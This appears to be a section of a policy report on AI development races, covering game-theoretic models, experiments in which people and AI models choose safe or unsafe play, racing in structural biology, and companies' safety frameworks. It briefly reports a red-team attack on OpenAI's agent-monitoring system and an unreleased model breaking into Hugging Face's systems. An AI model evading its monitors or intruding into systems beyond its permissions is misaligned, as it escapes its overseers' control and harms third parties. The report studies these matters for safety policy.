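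An evaluator at one company also lets rivals see more of that company's progress, but the company learns nothing more about theirs. METR has worked inside other companies, but often on narrower questions. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. This work helps show whether OpenAI would notice its own AI misbehaving, but it doesn't measure how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are or how quickly they are improving. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires that information from both sides.

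### Tests before release and a possible common measure

Outside testers also examine some models shortly before release. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run tests. A government that tests several companies' models in the same way can compare them and keep each company's results from its rivals. But the government sees a model near the end of the lag, when the developer may already have used it internally for months, and may never see a model that the developer decides not to release.

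Developers could also publish a common measure of their progress, such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the words or symbols that actually come next.

Developers already track loss during training, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to grade answers. But a fair comparison between developers' models would need a text that no developer had used in training. It would also have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into units of different sizes.

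Even then, loss would measure progress only in the first stage of training. A developer could make its models much more capable in later stages without improving the published figure, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It could also stop publishing when the numbers became inconvenient. An embedded evaluator could prevent that by measuring each new internal model on the same secret text and reporting the results on a fixed schedule.

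## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The models so far mostly assume that developers work out which choice serves them best. Real people often don't, so researchers have put people, and lately AI models, into simplified races to see what they choose. These experiments adapt a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice.

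### A race in which developers copy success

Two developers work towards a final prize over many rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely, at speed 1, or unsafely, at a higher speed *s*. Safe work also costs more. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that risk. Both developers earn something each round, and the faster one gets the larger share.

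Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Now and then a developer compares its earnings with another's and usually copies the other's strategy if the other earns more, so successful strategies spread.

When the prize is near, it matters far more than the earnings along the way. If *v* is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach it, two safe developers earn *v*/2 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*, so they earn an average of (1 − *p*)*sv*/2 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids that loss, so it earns an average of (1 − *p*)*sv*, while the safe developer gets almost nothing.

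When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But safe work spreads only if it is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more on average than unsafe work against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe work earns *v*/4 on average against such a rival and unsafe work earns 3(1 − *p*)*sv*/4, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, these two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe work takes over even though every developer would earn more if all worked safely. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Within this zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below *p* = 0.67 and a stag hunt above it, with unsafe work risk-dominant in the stag hunt.

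The zone grows with the number of developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize. With five developers, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe work spreads less when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Frontier AI doesn't have this structure, since a handful of companies all compete with one another.

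### Why a distant prize changes the result

If the prize is very far off, the earnings in each round matter more. In Han and colleagues' main example, with *s* = 1.5 and no chance of being caught, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. When the prize is this distant, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe only when *p* is above 0.5.

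A third strategy, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, becomes important in a long race. A developer using it against an unsafe rival loses a little in the first round and almost nothing afterwards. In the model, it beats constant unsafe work whenever *p* is above 0.25. When *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore take more care than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

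That advice depends on a questionable detail. The payoff formula leaves out the copying developer's risk of setbacks, even though that developer works unsafely from the second round onwards against an unsafe rival. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its strategy would win only above 0.5, and the excess caution would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same limit of 0.5 for this strategy when one developer's disaster also wipes out its rival's earnings. "Better off" refers only to the developers, so the model ignores harm to anyone else.

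### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each player ran a company and raced against one other player. In each round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then earned the same amounts as in the example above (1, 2, 2.4 or 0.6 units) and saw each other's choice, progress and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 0.2 chance of ending, which gives nine rounds on average.

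The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group.

Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. If both choose Safe, each expects 50 + 9 = 59 units. If one switches to Unsafe, that player wins the prize and earns 2.4 per round, a total of 121.6 units, but keeps this total only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the maximum risk. Switching lowers the player's expected earnings if 121.6(1 − *p*) is below 59, so both choosing Safe is an equilibrium when *p* is above 0.515.

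If both players choose Unsafe, each expects (50 + 18)(1 − *p*) = 68(1 − *p*). A player who switches to Safe loses the race and earns only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Mutual unsafe play is therefore an equilibrium when *p* is below 0.921. When *p* is between 0.515 and 0.921, mutual safe play is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed to choose Safe |
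|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Safe never pays |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% |

The last column shows how differently the two riskier groups should behave. At a maximum risk of 0.6, a player should choose Safe only if fairly sure that the rival will too, but at 0.9 a player should choose Safe if there is almost any chance that the rival will.

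Players could also change their choice during the race, which makes a player who always chooses Safe easy to exploit. A rival can win the race by half a step with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 0.9, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the rival's expected payoff from 59 to about 99 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. In the 0.9 group, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, loses the race and so never risks a setback. In a nine-round race, the player earns 16.6 units, compared with an expected 6.8 from choosing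 Unsafe in every round as the rival does.

### What people chose

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 0.1, 55.8% when it was 0.6 and 56.4% when it was 0.9. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they found no difference. Either people weren't making the calculation in the table or they trusted their rivals less than 3%.

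The higher figure at a risk of 0.1 is weak evidence that low risk encourages haste. The researchers added that group after seeing how the others had played, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 0.6 group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other personal characteristics.

A player's willingness to take risks didn't detectably predict how often they chose Unsafe either. Each player showed this willingness before the race by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain payment to a large but uncertain one.

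The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Players also tended to return to Safe after the rival did. Most people's choices thus depended on what the other side did, which fits the stag hunt better than a fixed urge to win.

Some of this apparent copying may arise because some pairs are more reckless than others throughout the race. When a second analysis accounts for such differences, the estimated effect of the rival's last move falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

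### Players who had fallen behind

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker than the evidence for copying. It comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player one step behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. That would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result is barely statistically significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and not significant otherwise.

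By contrast, after choosing Unsafe, players were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, the leader was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. Everyone moved at least one step per round and gained an extra half step from each Unsafe choice, so the player behind was always the one who had chosen Unsafe less often. People who like to rush end up ahead and keep rushing, which could hide a tendency for others to gamble when they fall behind. An experiment would have to give some players a random head start to separate the effect of being ahead or behind from a player's taste for rushing.

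### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

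Five of the seven are small, low-cost models, so the table is no guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

Of the models, GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it responds to its rival differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, whereas GPT-5.4-nano's next move depended very little on it. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose moves depended on its rival's in a similar way to people's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

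Some models responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 0.1 and almost never when it was 0.9. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% over the same range. But GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level, even 0.1, where caution is never the better choice in the simple version of the game.

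A sentence describing the company's executive affected the models' choices more than the rules did. In the seven models given this test, replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence of any stable attitude to risk.

Models may also make their choices without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's choices varied with the story around the game only when P meant Safe.

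Two of the AI models also played races among three, four and five companies. Going by Han and colleagues' model, unsafe play should become more common as companies join. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily, but adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of companies.

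In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal has the same cause as in the human data, which is that choosing Unsafe puts a company in the lead. Position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

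### When a laggard has reason to gamble

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) helps explain why position might matter in some races and not in others. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology, and each gradually learns how to use it safely. At any point, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and winning leaves it unchanged.

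In a simplified version, suppose that the state behind is certain to lose unless it deploys now. If it deploys, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise still loses. Its expected cost is *d* + (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*, compared with *e* if it waits, so gambling is better when

*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*)

With a 20% chance of disaster, a laggard with a 30% chance of winning gambles if enmity (*e*) is above 0.4, while one with a 5% chance gambles only if *e* is above 0.8. The full model has many rounds, but Stafford and colleagues similarly find that a laggard is dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. In such a race, the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

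The formula also explains why making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. Safer technology lowers *d*, which makes gambling attractive to states that would otherwise have waited. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with *e* = 0.3, the laggard holds back if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster between about 17% and 20%. Just below 17%, both states always deploy it, and the race is more likely to end in disaster overall.

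In the human experiment, a winner earned about 110 units, a loser about 10 and a player who had a setback nothing. Compared with winning, losing was therefore about nine tenths as bad as a setback. This gave players who were behind a strong reason to gamble, so the weak effect of being behind in the data is a little surprising. However, these players didn't know how many rounds remained and could hope to catch up later.

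### Racing and quality in structural biology

The best field evidence on haste comes from scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit these structures. The archive records when each team made progress and includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment resolved.

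Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from facts known before researchers started work on it, such as the number of existing papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished work on them more than two months faster, but the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

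Hill and Stein found evidence that competition contributes to the lower quality of work on high-potential proteins, though these proteins might also be harder to solve. Quality fell less steeply with potential among structural genomics groups, which have a publicly funded mission to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply in their work as in other groups' work.

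They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey measured stated intentions, but its results match the archive data and show that the effect isn't limited to proteins.

Later teams usually repaired the damage by solving the same structure again. Since this normally takes a new experiment, Hill and Stein estimate that the repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

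The prize that caused this haste was limited. In an earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that the winners of such races get more attention but don't take everything. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Competition can evidently make people less careful even when second place is worth a good deal, as it probably is for AI companies.

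### From players and scientists to AI companies

Hill and Stein's result applies to AI better than the laboratory findings do, because their subjects were professionals whose careers depended on the outcome. The direction of the effect is probably the same, so a developer that fears a rival will launch first is likely to check less. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because there is no way to convert a loss of detail in a protein structure into a number of skipped safety tests. The finding about later repair doesn't carry over either, because a company can patch a faulty model after release but can't undo a catastrophe.

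Companies may also copy each other, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, but those players saw every move their rival made, whereas companies mostly see launches. If companies copy what they see, they will copy haste more than caution, unless someone makes their rivals' precautions visible. The players also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, which companies can do within the limits of competition law.

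The risk in the experiment is the hardest part to apply to AI development. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied, so losing was safe. If the hazard were shared, losers could be harmed too. That could make people more careful, because they couldn't escape the danger by falling behind, or less careful, because their own caution would no longer protect them. An experiment with a shared hazard could show which happens, but neither of these two included one.

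The AI models are poor substitutes for human players, but their behaviour will still matter if companies let AI agents decide how long to test or when to release. Given the effect of the executive's description, a company that told its agents to take bold risks could make them rush far more than it intended, even if the same models would have been cautious without that instruction.

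## The case that early safety standards restrain the race

Players in the race experiments tended to copy their rival's last move, so how a race starts can shape the rest of it. The argument for early safety standards is that they can get developers to act carefully before rushing becomes a habit. Standards can lead developers to expect the same behaviour from one another, let each promise care on condition that the others do too, and penalise anyone who breaks the rules. How much of this is needed depends on the prize for being first.

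### Expectations, conditional promises and penalties

In the two-player table with *b* = 1.5, a developer does better by being careful if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will be careful too. Two well-meaning developers can be less sure than that because one takes "careful" to mean six weeks of testing and the other takes it to mean two. With a published rule, such as six weeks of outside testing before every release, both know what to expect. Game theorists call such an obvious shared expectation a focal point. If the rule raises each developer's confidence above 67%, it needs no enforcement, because both do better by following it.

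With *b* = 2.5, expecting each other to be careful is no longer enough to keep both developers careful. A developer that is certain its rival will be careful gets 4.5 by rushing and 4 by being careful.

A can close that gap with a binding promise to be careful if B is careful and to rush if B rushes. B then gets 4 for being careful and 1 for rushing, because it can no longer rush alone. This works however large *b* is, and it is safer for A than an unconditional promise to be careful, because A gets 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. But A has to see what B does before acting, and something must hold A to its promise, because A would gain 0.5 by breaking it once B has been careful.

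A penalty can discourage rushing even if developers make no promise. If a developer loses *f* for rushing, it gets 4.5 − *f* when it rushes alone and 1 − *f* when both developers rush.

| Penalty *f* | Is mutual care an equilibrium? | Is mutual rushing an equilibrium? | Confidence in the rival needed to choose care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | Yes | Care never pays |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 80% |
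| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| 1.1 | Yes | No | None |

Mutual care becomes an equilibrium at *f* = 0.5, where a developer gets no more from being the only one to rush than from mutual care. Against a rival equally likely to rush or be careful, a careful developer gets 2 on average and a rushing one gets 2.75 − *f*, so care is risk-dominant when *f* is above 0.75. When *f* is above 1, a developer does better by being careful even if it is sure its rival will rush, and mutual care is the only equilibrium.

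The penalty can therefore be much smaller than the prize. It must rise if developers who rush often escape it, so a regulator that catches only half of them must double the fine to get the same effect.

The middle rows also show that some penalties work only if a regulator introduces them before developers start rushing. Suppose the penalty is 0.6. If both developers are already careful, neither will start rushing, because that would lower its payoff from 4 to 3.9. If both are already rushing, neither will stop, because stopping alone would lower its payoff from 0.4 to 0.

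### Who adopts a standard first

Without a regulator, some company has to adopt a safety standard first and hope that others follow. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, studied this problem for technical standards, asking whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one was available. They found that it can't if firms have the same preferences and know everything relevant about each other, because each firm then knows that the others will follow it to the better standard.

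When firms in Farrell and Saloner's model are unsure of each other's preferences, a firm that is very keen on the new standard adopts it at once, but a moderately keen firm adopts it only if another firm does so first. Two moderately keen firms may therefore both wait forever, although both would gain by switching together. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". They find that talking beforehand solves the problem when both firms want to switch, but can increase inertia when only one does.

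The table gives a similar result. With *b* = 1.5, suppose A adopts a careful policy that everyone can see and that A can't quickly abandon. B then gets 4 by following and 3.5 by rushing, so it follows. But A may not know how much B would gain by being first. If *b* is actually 2.5 for B, B will rush and leave A with 0. A should adopt the policy first only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will follow, because A gets 1 if both rush. Two developers that would each have followed can both keep rushing because each underestimates the chance that the other would follow.

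Adopting a safety standard early is riskier than adopting a technical format early, because a rival with a large enough *b* gains most from rushing when the early adopter is careful.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, combine conditional promises with penalties. They return to the race in which developers copy whoever earns more, with a large prize close at hand and unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Before each race, two developers can commit to working safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. They may use any of five strategies:

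- commit, work safely if the other commits and unsafely if it doesn't, and punish a partner that cheats
- do the same, but never punish
- commit, then cheat by working unsafely
- refuse to commit and work unsafely
- refuse to commit but work safely anyway

Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its safety commitment. It also slows down the developer that carries it out, unless an outside institution does the punishing. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces no punishment.

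Suppose unsafe work carries a 60% risk of a setback, and let *v* again be the prize divided by the number of rounds that safe work takes. Two safe developers earn 0.5*v* each per round. A developer that works unsafely against a rival that is always safe earns 0.6*v* on average, which is why unsafe work spreads when there are no commitments. But if the rival works safely only when the other developer also commits, a developer that refuses to commit leads both to work unsafely, and each earns only 0.3*v*. A developer therefore gains by refusing only if two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, which requires a risk below 33%.

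Developers may still be tempted to cheat. In the main example, when an honest developer punishes a cheat, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer still finishes first. If punishing instead reduces the honest developer's speed to zero, the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishment is this inefficient.

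The simulations mostly follow this reasoning. When the risk is low, developers that work unsafely and refuse to commit dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all were safe but unsafe work would otherwise take over, those that commit and punish dominate. At higher risks, developers work safely without any commitment. The results are similar when an institution punishes instead. Reducing its penalty from 1 to 0.5 makes the scheme less effective in the dilemma zone, as expected, because a cheat then moves as fast as an honest developer.

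Han and colleagues compare this with punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer has committed to anything. When punishment is severe but burdens the punisher little, that policy also suppresses fast work when the risk is low, even though developers as a group would then earn more by working fast. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem without anyone having to measure the risk beforehand, which is attractive for an early standard because nobody yet knows how large the risk is.

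However, like the original model, this one leaves out harm to the public. Counting that harm would add to the drawbacks of the freedom to refuse. The model also covers only pairs of developers and lets one slow down the other for breaking its word, which AI companies can't normally do. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that reputation already works this way. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then lead others to adopt it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

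Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he expects detailed public accounts of risk to improve outside oversight. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field.

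Suppose that when one developer is careful and the other rushes, recruits and customers worth *r* move from the rusher to the careful one. With *b* = 2.5, the lone rusher gets 4.5 − *r* and the careful developer gets *r*. Care becomes an equilibrium at *r* = 0.5, becomes risk-dominant above 0.75 and is the only equilibrium above 1, the same thresholds as for the fine. Reputation can therefore restrain developers as a regulator would, if enough people act on it. Once both developers are careful, the prospect of losing staff is enough to keep them careful, so nobody has to change jobs.

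Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. No one has measured how much talent or business a company loses by being careless. If his argument is right, safety practices that are visible and easy to adopt should spread further than those that are demanding or hidden. Recruits and journalists can easily see whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it gave its testers enough time.

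### What companies copied from one another

Published safety frameworks are the best test of this prediction. In a safety framework, a developer describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that its goal had been to give others an example to draw on (recorded on its page of updates, Anthropic 2026).

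OpenAI followed later in 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

Governments were pushing in the same direction, so recruitment probably doesn't explain all of this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. Nine of METR's twelve companies adopted their frameworks after Google DeepMind's, so most of the spread came at the very end of May 2024 or later. Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments an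 important step towards common standards when it updated its own framework in February 2025. The summit gave the companies a focal point and let them make their promises together, so none had to go first.

Companies have copied details directly from one another. Anthropic introduced separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards in October 2024. OpenAI adopted similar reports six months later in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes the parallel in a footnote. The framework also credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among its influences.

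The companies set different limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but one of Anthropic's triggers is roughly double the normal rate of progress. OpenAI's corresponding trigger, for its highest danger level, is five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. A company whose AI had tripled its rate of progress could be past Anthropic's trigger but well short of OpenAI's. In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, while Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation.

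OpenAI and Google DeepMind also differ on when to stop developing a dangerous model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to halting development of a model that reaches a "Critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse by customers before it releases a model externally, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. It also has rules for protecting a model from theft.

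More developers have therefore adopted the form of these frameworks than their most demanding terms, which is consistent with the prediction. The frameworks give developers a shared vocabulary, but developers have not all agreed to the same limit.

OpenAI's halt rule is a partial exception, because keeping the promise would require a sacrifice and the company later had occasion to use it. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and said it needed stronger safeguards.

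This is fairly good evidence that a threshold written in advance can slow a developer down. But the framework wasn't the only pressure. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to that breach. The company was also rewriting the framework just as its models reached the highest level in it. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

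### When rivals go ahead

A company that writes its own standard can also loosen it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, which it described as keeping what had worked and improving the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

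Developers sometimes revise their safety standards for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and admitted that it had completed its most recent round three days late.

Competition was the stated reason for the change in 2026. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing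 ahead".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all take their rivals' safeguards into account, but in different ways.

| Company and version | What rivals must do or fail to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All relevant rivals show strong safety measures | Anthropic matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rival is close to a comparable model | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
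| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk of misuse |

Anthropic's two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promises don't cover the case where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so, but it doesn't promise to. It also commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though not necessarily to delaying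 until it has.

OpenAI's clause allows more but has tighter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has gone ahead, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. The company reasons that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

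The condition about staying ahead of the rival would stop the teams from repeatedly undercutting each other's precautions, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A careless company could still lead a more careful one to reduce its precautions towards the careless company's level, but not below it.

Google DeepMind attaches none of these conditions to its comparison with other models. It says that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation adopts similar ones. This reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from one poorly protected model, a second such model may add little. The reasoning is much weaker for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each new system could cause its own disaster. Google DeepMind's wording partly reflects this difference. The company doesn't list the safeguards on rivals' models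 among the considerations for judging whether it has reduced the risk from a model that can automate AI research, although it does compare its protection against theft with that of its rivals. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers it tracks, including AI that improves itself.

### Whether conditional promises still restrain

The revisions do show that a safety framework can't keep a company careful once it expects its rivals to be careless. Anthropic revised its framework even though it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so low confidence in its rivals was enough, as in a stag hunt.

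But rivals already had reason to doubt an unconditional promise, since in the table a developer that is the only careful one can always do better by rushing. A promise to match careful rivals commits a company to less and may be easier to believe. The committed developers in Han and colleagues' model do something similar.

The frameworks lack both the agreement between developers and the punishment for breaches that make commitments work in that model. Anthropic decides for itself whether its rivals have met its conditions, and acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell. The condition is also hard to meet because it covers every relevant rival. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did.

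If every company promised, as Anthropic has, to match careful rivals, they could all keep that promise whether all of them were careful or none were. One company would still have to be careful first. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead would make it go first, but only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Such evidence will be rare while companies release comparable models within days of each other.

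Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety. In the shorter run, it suggests, independent bodies such as auditors might enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. California has instead given some legal force to the companies' own frameworks through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with providing a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

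California's SB 53 adds the penalty that voluntary frameworks lacked. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it, so they can no longer gain an edge by publishing nothing. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company to which this duty applies. Each company also chooses its own thresholds, and can loosen its framework without permission or penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

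## The case that early standards leave the race as fast or make it faster

California's law, like most safety standards, doesn't limit how fast a developer may advance. Critics of early standards argue that such rules leave the race as fast as before, and that some could speed it up by making it less dangerous or more profitable to rush.

### An accord on safety that leaves speed alone

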